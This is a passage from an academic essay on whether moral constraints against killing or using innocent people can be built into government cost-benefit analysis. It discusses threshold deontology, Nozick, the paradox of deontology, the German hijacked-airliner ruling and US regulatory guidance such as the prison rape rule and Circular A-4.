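Steiker also objects that an execution is a punishment, and a punishment can be unjust because it is disproportionate to the crime or because the state imposes it unequally. This objection does not depend on comparing killings. If only the number of lives matters, she asks, why not inflict something far more brutal than execution, or punish a murderer by harming innocent members of his family? *Killing in Good Conscience*, another reply, warns that the argument would justify other injustices by the state. *Is Capital Punishment Immoral Even If It Deters Murder?* argues more narrowly that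 considerations of justice rule out the death penalty in the United States at present, even if it deters.

Sunstein and Vermeule could answer some of these objections by adding a rule against punishing innocent people. But they would then have to explain why that rule binds a government that could save more lives by breaking it, and their explanation would probably rely on the kind of constraint they hoped to avoid.

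Lee also argues that Sunstein and Vermeule attack the wrong distinction. A government always acts, but it can still allow harm without doing harm. Otherwise we would have to say that Congress killed 12,545 people by repealing the national speed limit in 1995, since researchers attribute that many road deaths over the following decade to the repeal. We might also have to say that Congress must impose an absurdly low limit.

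Yet Lee doubts that the distinction between doing and allowing is enough for a government to answer their challenge, because the state has a duty to protect its citizens. He imagines a prisoner, Sophie, whose guard offers to free her five children if she shoots a man named Bruno. If she refuses, the children stay in a prison where they may well die. Lee thinks that if Bruno murdered her husband and has escaped punishment, her duty to her children might outweigh her duty not to kill him. But he says that a father may not kill a stranger to obtain organs for his five dying children. The subjects of Programme B are innocent, like the stranger, so Lee's examples do not support killing them.

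Lee's own defence of limits on punishment starts from the state's unusual power to imprison people and publicly condemn them while forbidding anyone else to take revenge. To hold that power legitimately, the state has to identify wrongdoers correctly and punish them no more than they deserve. This explains why a government might have to keep strict standards of proof even if looser ones would prevent some murders. But the explanation is specific to criminal law, so an analyst could not use it to decide where to set a speed limit.

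### Intention and public office

David Enoch (2007), in *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State*, argues that the distinction between intending a death and only foreseeing it has no intrinsic moral significance for state action, even if it has some for individuals. Sunstein and Vermeule give one reason to doubt that the distinction matters for governments. Voters, legislators, administrators and judges all help to make a policy, and it is hard to find one intention behind what they produce together.

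An analyst can keep the distinction despite these doubts in two ways. The first is to treat intention as evidence about what officials will do next. Officials who regret a side effect will fund research to prevent it, but officials whose plan depends on the harm have a reason to make sure it happens. The second is to ignore states of mind and ask how the policy works. Programme B works only by using ten people's bodies, whatever the minister, the parliament or the doctors intend. Enoch might still deny that this feature matters in itself when a state is the agent, but he could not object that nobody can identify it.

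When people at different levels have different aims, the analyst should say whose intention is in question. In *Foreseeing Intended Harm*, Enoch considers a leader who decides on war while expecting that soldiers will intentionally harm innocent people. According to the talk's abstract, the leader foresees this harm but does not intend it. The harm does not necessarily make the war unjustified, but it is morally relevant.

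Nagel takes a position between Goodin's and a strict deontologist's. He thinks morality is concerned with both what will happen and what one is doing, and that results deserve more weight in public life than in private life. A poor man who takes a rich man's wallet at gunpoint commits robbery, but a government that taxes the rich man to pay for the poor man's health care may act legitimately, even though it also uses threats, because the tax comes from an impersonal institution that treats people according to general rules. Nagel says something similar about conscription, which no private person could impose on a neighbour.

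But Nagel doesn't think large benefits can justify everything a state might do. He thinks constraints still forbid torture and massacre, for example. He also thinks officials can't escape constraints by appealing to the duties of their job, any more than a hit man can acquire an obligation to kill by signing a contract with the Mafia. He warns that when a public role focuses narrowly on results because courts and constitutions set limits elsewhere, the people in that role may come to believe that no limits exist. Cost-benefit analysts seem to face this risk, since their instructions may mention only total costs and benefits.

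### The German ruling on hijacked airliners

On 15 February 2006, the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision of the Aviation Security Act of 2005 that allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if hijackers evidently meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. The court held that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons for this purpose, and that shooting down an aircraft with innocent people on board would violate their right to life in combination with the guarantee of human dignity.

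According to the court, the state would be treating the passengers and crew as mere objects in an operation to rescue others. It considered several replies and rejected them all:

- Passengers do not consent to being shot down by boarding an aircraft, and the court called that idea an unrealistic fiction.
- It makes no difference that the passengers would probably die soon anyway, because the constitution protects a life however short it is likely to be.
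- Nobody may regard the passengers as part of the hijackers' weapon, since that is itself a way of treating them as things.
- The state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but may fulfil it only by means that the constitution allows.

The court also doubted that officials could be sure of the facts in the few minutes available. If the hijackers were the only people on board, shooting down the plane would not violate their dignity, because the state would be holding them responsible for a situation they had created.

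A consequentialist will find the ruling hard to accept. If an airliner carrying 100 people is about to hit a stadium holding 5,000, shooting it down would save thousands and take only a few minutes of life from the passengers. Many defenders of the doctrine of double effect might also permit it, because the passengers' deaths do not help to stop the aircraft. Shooting it down would work just as well if the hijackers were alone on board. In this respect the case resembles Trolley more than Transplant, so the court's constraint forbids more than using people as a means in Quinn's sense.

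The ruling also makes the duty not to kill stricter than the duty to protect, which Sunstein and Vermeule say a government may not do. It doesn't prove them wrong, because it only interprets the German constitution, but it shows that a legal system can hold a government to this distinction. An analyst working in Germany could not recommend shooting down the airliner just because it would save more lives. The court did leave open whether the state could demand such a sacrifice to repel an attack aimed at destroying the political and legal order.

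### Public trust in utilitarian leaders

Officials also have to consider whether people will trust them. Everett, Colombatto, Awad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, an experiment with 23,929 participants in 22 countries. They distinguished two parts of utilitarianism. Impartial beneficence means caring about everyone's welfare equally. Instrumental harm, also called sacrificial harm, means accepting harm to some people to help more people.

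The participants read about leaders who had taken a utilitarian or non-utilitarian position on a dilemma from the COVID-19 pandemic. One dilemma about impartial beneficence was whether a country should keep medicine for its own citizens or send it wherever it would do the most good. The dilemmas about instrumental harm included how to ration ventilators. The researchers analysed trust ratings from 17,591 people and the votes of 12,638 people who chose a leader to handle a charitable donation, knowing that the leader could keep some of the money.

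On both measures, participants trusted leaders more if they endorsed impartial beneficence and less if they endorsed instrumental harm. This fits part of Goodin's view, since people seem to want leaders to be impartial, but it counts against assuming that they also want leaders to sacrifice some people for others. The leaders were hypothetical and the dilemmas all concerned one pandemic, so the result may not hold for other policies. A loss of trust also does not show that a decision was wrong. But people who distrust a health ministry may refuse its vaccines, and a utilitarian official would have to count the resulting deaths.

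## Keeping constraints outside the sum: prohibitions and thresholds

The simplest way to respect constraints in a cost-benefit analysis is to remove the forbidden policies before ranking the rest. If three health programmes would save 700, 900 and 990 lives net, and the third is the forced experiment, the ministry adopts the one that saves 900. Nobody has to assign a value to the wrong of forced experiments, but the analyst can still tell the minister that respecting the constraint saves 90 fewer lives.

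Sometimes every available policy breaks a constraint, for instance when an earlier government made two promises and the budget covers only one. Striking out the forbidden policies then leaves nothing to choose from.

### Nozick's side constraints

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of absolute or nearly absolute prohibitions in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He called them side constraints because they limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal and are not themselves goals. He contrasted them with a "utilitarianism of rights", which would minimise the total of rights violations, weighted by seriousness. LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* gives the example of an official who could calm a mob by punishing a man she knows to be innocent. A utilitarianism of rights would require her to punish him if the mob would otherwise violate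 more rights than she does, whereas a side constraint would forbid it.

An analyst could adopt a utilitarianism of rights by accident. Suppose a table of effects includes a row for wrongful imprisonment, and a proposed law would let the police lock up 50 innocent people to stop gangs from kidnapping 200. The row would show an improvement of 150. Nozick would say that the 50 have a complaint against the state that this figure leaves out.

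Nozick's argument starts from the fact that people lead separate lives. Someone who visits the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, so the person who suffers is also the one who benefits. Society has no life of its own, so it cannot benefit from a sacrifice in this way. If we use one man for the sake of others, they gain and he gets nothing in return.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* replies that a utilitarian need not believe in a social entity. She can hold that it is rational to reduce losses, whoever bears them, and that going to the dentist is the special case in which only one person is affected. The entry adds that even if no gain to others could outweigh a person's loss, it might follow only that he has no duty to make the sacrifice. Nozick also needs the claim that anyone who imposes the sacrifice on him wrongs him.

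Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely", since the separateness of persons might make it harder to justify harming one person for others without making it impossible. In a footnote, Nozick leaves open whether constraints may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

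Nozick also relaxes side constraints for lesser harms. If every uninvited effect on another person's body or property broke a constraint, a government could hardly permit a factory or a road. He allows some of these effects if the people who suffer them receive full compensation. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which approves a policy if the winners gain more than the losers lose, whether or not anyone compensates the losers. It still does not permit Programme B, because nobody can compensate the dead. Nozick was uneasy about the idea, and conceded elsewhere in the book that a system of this kind still uses people as means.

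### The paradox of deontology

Suppose five gunmen are each about to murder someone, and you can stop all of them only by murdering a sixth person. A constraint against murder forbids this, so five murders take place instead of one. Scheffler (1985) asks, "How can the minimization of morally objectionable conduct be morally unacceptable?" Philosophers call this problem the paradox of deontology.

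It arises most clearly when the harms are of the same kind. Otsuka (2011), in *Are deontological constraints irrational?*, imagines forcing a worker to die repairing a fault in the broadcast of a World Cup match that a billion people are enjoying. A utilitarian could oppose this too, by denying that any number of such small pleasures outweighs a life. But each of the six people in the gunmen case would lose the same thing, so a utilitarian has no such reason to spare the sixth.

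One reply is that the paradox comes from mistaking a prohibition for a goal. Lippert-Rasmussen (1999) argues in *In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?* that someone who refuses to kill the sixth person does not fail at any aim set by the constraint, because the constraint does not require her to minimise murders. This seems right, and it answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't explain why morality should contain the prohibition rather than the goal.

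Another reply compares the gunmen with a flood. Most people think you may not kill someone to save five others from drowning. The five would lose just as much by drowning as by being shot, so it is hard to see why you may kill a sixth person to save them from gunmen. If so, the paradox adds little to the older question of why we may not kill one person to save five.

A deontologist might also say that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves. Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, thinks this makes the constraint rational but still puzzling, because it seems morally inappropriate to worry about one's own record when five lives are at stake. The philosopher Frances Kamm raised a different difficulty. Suppose you planted a bomb yesterday that will kill five people, and today you can stop it only by killing someone else. If you cared only about how many murders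 you commit, you should kill that person, but most deontologists think you still may not.

Kamm's own explanation focuses on the victims. If morality forbids killing one person to prevent five murders, then no one, including the five, may be used in this way, and everyone is to that extent inviolable. They would all lack this status if morality permitted the killing. The status depends on what others are permitted to do to us, not on what happens to us, so a murder does not destroy it. Killing the one person would therefore save five lives without making anyone more inviolable.

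Critics have two main worries about this appeal to inviolability. First, Kamm and Thomas Nagel both suggest that the world is better if it contains inviolable beings, but we can't usually infer that something is true because it would be good if it were. Second, inviolability may not be the only status worth having. If it is permissible to kill one person to save five, each of us has less protection against being used to save others but a stronger claim to be saved. Bruns defends a version of Kamm's view on which our moral standing takes priority over what might happen to us. Someone who doubts that priority will probably not think this solves the paradox.

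### Chappell's version of the paradox

Richard Yetter Chappell has recently tried to show that constraints conflict with something deontologists themselves believe. Chappell (2021), in *The Cost of Constraints*, compares four outcomes in which five people are about to commit murder and a sixth, the protagonist, has to decide what to do:

- Five Killings: the protagonist does nothing, and the five murders go ahead.
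- One Killing to Prevent Five: the protagonist kills someone and thereby stops the five murders.
- Failed Prevention: the protagonist kills someone for the same reason, but the five murders go ahead anyway.
- Six Killings: the protagonist kills someone for fun, and the five murders go ahead.

Chappell assumes that if an act is wrong, bystanders as well as the agent should prefer that the agent choose a permissible alternative. A deontologist must then prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five. Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings, since the same number die and the motive is better. Six Killings is worse than Five Killings by one ordinary murder.

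One Killing to Prevent Five and Failed Prevention therefore both lie between Five Killings and Six Killings. If Five Killings has a value of 0 and Six Killings has a value of −1, One Killing to Prevent Five is below 0 and Failed Prevention is at least −1, so they differ by less than one murder. But Failed Prevention contains everything bad in One Killing to Prevent Five, plus five more murders. Once the protagonist has killed his victim, surely it matters enormously whether the other five survive. The abstract of Chappell's *Preference and Prevention* (2022) concludes that constraints are incompatible with taking their own violations seriously.

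Kieran Setiya, who accepts the constraint, has argued that One Killing to Prevent Five starts out as badly as Five Killings and then gets worse. He thinks the harm has already occurred once people will die unless someone wrongly kills to save them. Chappell replies that saving them would then achieve little, which is very hard to believe.

A commenter on Chappell's post proposed a better answer, which is to deny that we must always prefer the permissible act. Claims about which outcome is best (axiological claims) differ from claims about what one ought to do (deontic claims), so a deontologist could say that One Killing to Prevent Five is the better outcome but that the protagonist must not bring it about. Chappell objects that everyone would then have reason to hope that the protagonist commits murder, and asks why the protagonist should care more about avoiding wrongness than about doing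 what everyone rightly wants.

This is a drawback of the answer, but it seems bearable. People can be relieved that five hostages are alive and still want to prosecute the man who killed an innocent bystander to free them. It is more uncomfortable to hope beforehand that he will do it. Still, a minister who asks whether she may authorise the forced experiment wants to know what the government is permitted to do. An analyst can tell her both that the experiment would have the best results and that she must not approve it.

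### Moderate deontology as a formula

Moderate deontologists think a policy may break a moral constraint if the stakes are high enough. In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, Zamir and Medina (2010) propose building this view into economic analysis with threshold functions. Such a policy would be permissible only if its net benefit exceeds a threshold, which may be a fixed amount, a multiple of the harm, or a combination of both.

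When benefits and harms are both measured in lives, one can write a simple threshold function as

b > K + m × h

where b is the number of people the policy saves, h is the number it kills by breaking the constraint, K is a fixed amount and m is a multiplier. If K is 0 and m is 1, the policy only has to save more people than it kills, and the constraint has disappeared. An absolutist thinks that no finite K or m would be high enough.

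The analyst also has to decide what to include in b. Michael Moore, a legal philosopher and moderate deontologist, gives more weight to preventing horrible results than to benefiting people who are already doing well. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, reports that Zamir and Medina rank lives above money. Suppose that Programme B's treatment saved 1,000 lives and also added $1 trillion to national income. At $9 million per statistical life, the added income is equivalent to about 111,000 more lives. Including it in b could be enough to justify killing ten people to make the rest of us richer.

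In their chapter on free speech, Zamir and Medina discuss not counting harms that are remote in time, improbable or small, as well as offence and harms that speech causes by rational persuasion. Under the last exclusion, if a pamphlet persuaded parents by argument to refuse a vaccine, a government could not count the resulting illness as a reason for banning the pamphlet. Other facts may change the threshold itself. In discussing the fight against terrorism, they consider how likely an attack is and how far the person the state would harm is to blame for it.

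A policy should also get credit only for what it achieves beyond the best permissible alternative. If the forced experiment would save 60,000 people but a trial with willing volunteers would save 55,000, the experiment's benefit is 5,000 lives.

### Programme B under three thresholds

Suppose that Programme B still kills ten people but there is no permissible alternative, so everyone it saves counts in its favour. For illustration, a fixed threshold might require a net gain of more than 50,000 lives (K = 50,000, m = 1), so Programme B would have to save more than 50,010 people. A multiplying threshold might require more than 2,000 lives saved for each person killed (K = 0, m = 2,000), so it would have to save more than 20,000. A combined threshold with K = 50,000 and m = 2,000 would require it to save more than 70,000.

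| Lives saved by killing ten people | Fixed threshold | Multiplying threshold | Combined threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 30,000 | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 60,000 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 100,000 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 1,000,000 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

All three thresholds forbid the original programme and permit the one that saves a million. But the fixed threshold gives strange results as the number of victims grows. If a treatment would save a million people, the fixed threshold allows the government to kill as many as 949,999 others to develop it, because that still leaves a net gain of more than 50,000 lives. Once the policy has met the fixed amount, each further killing counts only as the loss of one life. The multiplying threshold allows at most 499 killings, and the combined threshold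 allows at most 474.

With a fixed threshold, whether a policy is permissible can also depend on how it is divided into acts. Suppose that each execution prevented eighteen murders, though the evidence does not support this. One execution would have a net gain of 17 lives, far below the threshold of 50,000. But a programme of 3,000 executions would save 54,000 people and kill 3,000, so its net gain of 51,000 would pass. Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, holds that whether some behaviour is permissible cannot depend on whether we count it as one action or several. The fixed threshold violates this principle, but the multiplying threshold does not, at least in this case, because the ratio of people saved to people killed is 18 to 1 for both one execution and 3,000.

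(Huemer's own target is constraints in general: he describes two ways of adjusting prisoners' torture, each of which a constraint forbids, that together leave both prisoners in less pain.)

The example also supports Steiker's claim that accepting thresholds does not commit anyone to supporting capital punishment, even if it deters. Saving eighteen lives for one is well short of saving 2,000 for one. Someone who thinks that a murderer's guilt lowers the threshold might disagree, but would have to say by how much.

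### Is any threshold arbitrary?

In *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), the legal philosopher Larry Alexander criticises Moore's version of moderate deontology by asking why a threshold should lie at 1,000 lives rather than 900 or 2,000. Alexander and Moore call this the most important difficulty for the view in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology.

Moore compares the threshold to a heap of stones. Nobody can say exactly how many stones make a heap, but heaps exist, so a boundary can be real without being sharp. However, an official near the boundary still has to approve or reject the experiment, and the comparison doesn't help her choose.

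Under the multiplying threshold, Programme B would be a terrible crime if it saved 20,000 people and permissible if it saved 20,001. It seems incredible that one more patient could make so much difference. Laws often draw somewhat arbitrary lines too, such as a voting age of 18, but everyone accepts that a voting age is partly a convention, and little depends on whether a person votes this year or next.

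The moderate can reply that if the reason against killing is strong but finite, the reasons for and against the experiment are almost equal at 20,000, so getting the answer wrong in either direction would be only slightly worse than getting it right. Consequentialists have a tipping point too. If a policy kills ten people and saves ten, one more life saved turns a policy they have no reason to adopt into one they must adopt. But consequentialists, unlike moderates, have a principled explanation of where the tipping point lies. They put it where gains equal losses because they give everyone's life the same weight, and nobody has a similar argument for putting it at 2,000.

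This is a good objection to any precise figure, but not to every threshold. Suppose a moderate is sure only that the multiplier lies between 500 and 5,000. Programme B is then forbidden if it saves fewer than 5,000 people, permitted if it saves more than 50,000, and unclear in between. The original programme saves 1,000, well below the unclear range, so it is forbidden.

Alexander also describes an odd result near the threshold. Suppose exactly 20,000 people have the disease. A doctor could deliberately infect one healthy person, bringing the total to 20,001, and the experiment that would save them all would become permissible. The obvious remedy is to exclude from b any danger that someone created to reach the threshold, but this adds another rule to the function and does not help if the extra patient catches the disease by chance.

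Moderate deontology differs from consequentialism with a heavier weight on killing, although the two can agree in some cases. Counting each killing as 2,000 deaths and adding everything up would give the same verdicts on Programme B, but not in the case of the five gunmen. There, the five murders would count as 10,000 deaths and murdering the sixth person as only 2,000, so the weighting implies that you should murder the sixth person to prevent the other five murders. To avoid this, you would have to give the extra weight only to the killing that you would commit yourself, which is not how consequentialists usually rank outcomes.

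### Can anyone measure a constraint?

Programme B is an easy case for measurement because it involves lives on both sides. Suppose instead that the police want to use confidential census answers to solve burglaries. A breach of confidence has no natural unit, and equating it with 340 burglaries may seem absurd.

Zamir and Medina devote a chapter of their book to objections of this kind, including the complaint that putting a price on moral values turns them into commodities. This complaint can be answered without setting a price, because two things can be comparable even if they lack a common unit. A minister may be confident that solving ten burglaries would not justify breaking the promise of confidentiality, and that preventing a nuclear attack would. She has then placed the threshold between the two without measuring either in money. This is enough for many decisions, but it will not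 produce the exact functions that economists are used to.

Courts already work roughly this way. American judges demand a stronger justification for restricting speech because of its content than for regulating the time and place of a march, and they do not express either standard as a number.

### Wonnell's critique

Wonnell doubts that mathematical functions can capture our moral judgements. We might think it permissible to kill ten innocent people only if doing so would save 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. We might also think it permissible to use an atomic bomb that killed 10 million innocent people if that were the only way to save a human race of 7 billion, but the same ratio would forbid it. Wonnell concludes that no linear function fits both judgements.

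This is true of a pure multiplier, but not of a threshold that combines a multiplier with a fixed amount. If K is 5,000 and m is 500, killing ten people requires saving more than 10,000, while killing 10 million requires saving about 5 billion, so the bomb is permitted. Wonnell could no doubt find a third case that this function gets wrong, and the moderate could then adjust it again. But at some point we would only be using the function to record judgements we had already made without it.

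He also argues that a function misrepresents what it is like to follow a rule. A decent official does not keep checking whether the stakes are high enough to justify a forced experiment. He cites Charles Fried's view that we should treat catastrophes as situations in which the normal categories of right and wrong do not apply. A moderate can accept most of this, because a threshold is a claim about what is permissible. Officials may still do better if they refuse to consider such experiments except in an emergency.

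Another disagreement is about options. Zamir and Medina think constraints apply to governments but options do not, so a government is not allowed to do less good just because doing more would be a burden to it. Wonnell disputes this, arguing that if individual taxpayers are free not to give more to the poor, perhaps a majority of them may also vote against a more generous programme.

Wonnell's most practical objection is that officials could abuse the method by choosing which acts to treat as constrained and where to put the threshold. Zamir and Medina defend free speech partly by appealing to the speaker's autonomy, but speech that ruins someone's reputation also takes away some of that person's freedom. An official could justify banning such speech by applying the constraint to the speaker, or allowing it by applying the constraint to the government. Wonnell also cites Christopher Kutz's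 warning that governments that accept a threshold for torture are likely to use torture too often.

An official can also abuse ordinary cost-benefit analysis by choosing a different discount rate to change the result. But a mistake about a constraint is more dangerous, because it may lead the government to torture or kill someone. A parliament could reduce this danger by setting the threshold before anyone proposes a particular policy, and by letting a court decide which acts are constrained. The analyst would then report only how many people Programme B saves for each person it kills.

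## Counting moral violations as costs, and choosing rules by their results

A constraint with a threshold stays outside the sum of costs and benefits, and someone has to decide separately when to override it. Many economists and consequentialists would rather include constraints in the analysis. They can put a price on moral violations, count violations as bad outcomes, or choose general rules by their results and judge acts by those rules.

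### Pricing moral commitments

People often suffer when they learn that someone has been wronged. Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argue that agencies should count this loss, and that the best measure is what people would pay to prevent the wrong. They imagine John, who suffers when dolphins suffer. A fishing rule that spares dolphins makes John better off, so the agency should count what he would pay for the rule as one of its benefits.

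Posner and Sunstein separate the harm to the dolphins from the loss to humans who care about them, and they do not think John's feelings make it wrong to kill dolphins. The price covers only the human loss, and they would even exclude someone who would pay to protect dolphins on principle but would feel no worse if they died.

Posner and Sunstein's best argument is that Congress often orders an agency to pursue a moral goal without saying how far to go. For example, it required the Securities and Exchange Commission to make companies disclose their use of minerals that finance armed groups in and around Congo. The commission estimated that this would cost industry $3–4 billion at first and $207–609 million a year afterwards, but said it could not quantify the benefits. A court accepted this, calling a comparison of lives with dollars "apples-to-bricks". Posner and Sunstein ask what the commission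 should have done if a slightly more effective rule had cost $50 billion, a question that refusing to put a price on the benefits leaves unanswered.

### The prison rape rule

The Prison Rape Elimination Act of 2003 required the US Department of Justice to write national standards for preventing sexual abuse in prisons. The department issued them in 2012, while Sunstein headed the White House office that reviews regulations.

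The Department of Justice's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) gives an estimate of more than 209,400 victims in American prisons, jails and juvenile centres in 2008. At least 78,500 adult inmates and 4,300 young people suffered the most serious forms of abuse. To value the prevention of such abuse, the department used two methods:

- Willingness to pay: studies of what people in general would pay to reduce crime gave about $310,000 per adult victim of the most serious abuse.
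- Victim compensation: the department estimated what a victim would accept for the injury, adding the cost of medical care to an amount for pain and suffering drawn mainly from jury verdicts. This gave about $480,000 for an adult and $675,000 for a juvenile.

The department preferred the second method, so its main result does not depend on what bystanders would pay. It estimated the total cost of sexual abuse in these facilities at about $52 billion a year.

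Full compliance with the standards would cost $468.5 million a year. The department used a break-even analysis to calculate how much abuse the standards would have to prevent for the benefit to cover the cost, but did not estimate how much they would prevent. In jails, for example, compliance would cost $163.4 million a year, and a 1% reduction in victims would be worth $260.1 million. The standards would therefore break even in jails if they reduced the number of victims by about 0.63% (163.4/260.1), or 686 of 109,181. Across all types of facility, they would have to spare 1,671 people a year. Other ways of counting and valuing the abuse gave figures of up to 2,329.

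This argument for the rule is persuasive because it doesn't depend on the exact prices. Even if every price were twice as high as it should be, the standards would need to spare only about 3,300 people a year, less than 2% of the victims.

But if the standards had spared only 1,000 people a year, they would have failed the test at the department's prices. Prisoners might reply that the state locks them up with dangerous people and has a duty to protect them even if the costs exceed the benefits. The department came close to agreeing when it noted that deliberate indifference to the risk of sexual assault violates prisoners' constitutional rights, and called the values behind those rights "paramount" among the benefits it could not price.

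But Congress did not treat the duty as unlimited. It prohibited standards that would impose "substantial additional costs" on prisons, and the department had to show that $468.5 million was only 0.6% of national spending on prisons. This seems defensible, because the government has to fund other duties besides protecting people. A constraint on what officials themselves may do is different. Nobody would use the same figures to decide whether a guard may assault a prisoner if the assault would save the state more than $480,000.

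### Prices track income and preference

The ministry described earlier must choose between a permissible programme that saves 900 people and a forced experiment that saves 990. At $9 million per statistical life, the additional 90 lives are worth $810 million. In a country of 10 million people, the experiment fails the cost-benefit test if citizens would pay $100 each to prevent it, a total of $1 billion, but passes if they would pay only $60 each. In a country of 20 million, it would fail at $60 each, even though the ten subjects undergo the same thing in all three cases.

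The price would fall to zero if citizens never heard about the experiment or despised the people in it. The Justice Department faced a mild version of this problem, because the study behind its $310,000 figure had asked about victims outside prison. The department considered whether people might pay less to protect prisoners, but refused to lower the figure on that basis. Posner and Sunstein see the appeal of this refusal but doubt that it fits the method, since an agency that measures welfare losses by asking people what they would pay has no obvious reason to ignore how they feel about prisoners. I think the department was right, and the reason must be that prisoners have a claim to protection that does not depend on how much other people care about them.

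Posner and Sunstein say agencies may ignore people's willingness to pay to keep races apart or to suppress a religion when those preferences conflict with the Constitution or a statute. This rule is sensible, but it takes the most important constraints from the law rather than from what people would pay. They leave open whether a strict welfarist would have to count the racist's loss.

A further problem is that rich people can pay more than poor people to prevent the same wrong. Posner and Sunstein reply that regulators do not help poor people by making them buy more safety than they want. This defence is reasonable when people are buying safety for themselves, but it fails when bystanders are paying to prevent a wrong to someone else, because the victim's claim should not be weaker when the bystanders are poor.

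### What US guidance requires now

The White House's 2023 revision of Circular A-4 addressed the income problem by letting agencies give more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer person. Its default formula multiplied each dollar by

(median income ÷ the person's income)^1.4

so a dollar counted about 2.6 times as much for someone on half the median income. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, published by Equitable Growth, defends this kind of weighting as a way to overcome bias against people on low incomes. Such weights correct for what people can afford, but not for what they prefer.

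According to Xie, the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but to other final rules only from January 2025, shortly before the White House revoked it. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, also revoked the revised companion guidance on federal programmes and reinstated the 1992 version.

The reinstated 2003 version of Circular A-4 requires agencies to describe important effects they cannot price, and recommends break-even analysis for them. It also requires agencies to report separately who gains and who loses. Executive Order 12866, from 1993, still requires agencies to consider costs and benefits that are hard to quantify. Executive Order 13563, from 2011, still allows them to consider equity, human dignity and fairness, and to discuss these values in words.

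An agency therefore has to report significant unpriced effects, and may appeal to dignity, but the guidance does not specify how much dignity should count. The Justice Department's 2010 rule on wheelchair access to toilets shows how break-even analysis can help. The department valued the time that users would save at about $900 million. It did not price the humiliation they would avoid, but calculated that the benefits would cover the costs if Americans on average valued each requirement at between 2 and 7 cents a year. It is easy to believe that dignity is worth that much. If the figure had been $70, officials would have known what value they had to judge, but the calculation would not have helped them judge it.

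Regulators have recently treated unpriced values unevenly. In October 2025, the White House regulatory office issued a memorandum to speed up the repeal of rules. JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation* reports that the memorandum lets values such as private liberty and market freedom justify a repeal even without numbers. According to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, the Environmental Protection Agency cited uncertainty in the estimates as its reason for no longer pricing the health benefits of cleaner air. Resources for the Future (2026) objects that the agency will still quantify companies' compliance costs, which makes the assessment unbalanced and departs from White House guidance. When costs are given in dollars, readers can easily mistake an unpriced benefit for no benefit.

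### Counting violations as bad outcomes

In *Rights and Agency* (1982), the economist Amartya Sen proposed counting rights violations as bad in themselves, whatever anyone would pay to prevent them. He called such a theory a goal rights system, because respect for rights is one of the goals by which it ranks outcomes. A goal rights system can include other goals, such as well-being, unlike Nozick's "utilitarianism of rights", which only minimises violations.

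Sen describes a gang that plans to beat up a shopkeeper named Ali. His friend Donna can warn him only by breaking into Charles's office to find out where Ali has gone. A strict side constraint against breaking in would forbid this. A utilitarian would have to count the gang's enjoyment of the beating, which might outweigh Ali's injuries if the gang were large enough. In a goal rights system, that enjoyment doesn't count in the gang's favor, and the beating can count as a far worse violation than the break-in. Donna should therefore break in under such a system, which is surely the right conclusion.

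Weighting violations doesn't help when they are equally serious. In the case of the five gunmen, a goal rights system treats five murders as worse than one, however heavily it weights murder, so it requires you to murder the sixth person to prevent the five.

Sen was aware of this problem and allowed the value of an outcome to depend on who is evaluating it. Suppose every death counts as a loss of 1, a murder by someone else adds a further loss of w, and a murder by you adds k × w. If you refuse, the total loss is 5 + 5w. If you murder the sixth person, it is 1 + kw. Refusing is therefore better, by your ranking, if

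1 + kw > 5 + 5w

If w is 10, k has to be greater than 5.4. Forbidding one murder that would prevent 1,000 others would require a k of about 1,100. The number k plays much the same role as the multiplier in a threshold function, and its correct value is just as hard to determine.

A ranking of this kind is awkward for policy analysis. Each official's own violations count more in that official's ranking, so the minister and the head of police may disagree about which policy has the best outcome even if they agree about every fact. The ministry could use one ranking for the government as a whole, but that ranking would permit one official to torture a prisoner to stop two other officials from doing the same, since all three violations would be the government's own.

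### Consequentializing and its limits

Some philosophers think every plausible moral theory can be rewritten as a form of consequentialism, a process they call consequentializing. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics names James Dreier and Douglas Portmore as defenders of the idea that the value of outcomes can be relative to the agent, which makes the rewriting possible. To consequentialize a theory, they rank outcomes so that the ranking gives the same verdicts as the theory about which acts are right. If a theory forbids you to lie to save someone's job, the ranking for you places the outcome in which you lie below the one in which that person loses the job.

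Campbell Brown (2011) argues in *Consequentialize This* that some theories cannot be treated this way. Brown starts from the idea that a consequentialist theory tells everyone to bring about the best available outcome, and divides it into three conditions. A theory must meet all three to count as consequentialist.

The first condition is agent-neutrality: everyone must use the same ranking of outcomes. Suppose Ann and Ben will each commit a murder if the other refuses to. Under a constraint against murder, Ann must prefer the outcome in which Ben is the murderer, and Ben must prefer the outcome in which Ann is. No single ranking can place each of these outcomes above the other. Dreier and Portmore would give Ann and Ben different rankings, but Brown would not call the resulting theory consequentialist.

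The second condition is that there are no moral dilemmas. When a government has made two promises and can afford to keep only one, some theories imply that whatever it does is wrong. A ranking of outcomes cannot imply this, because at least one available outcome is no worse than the rest.

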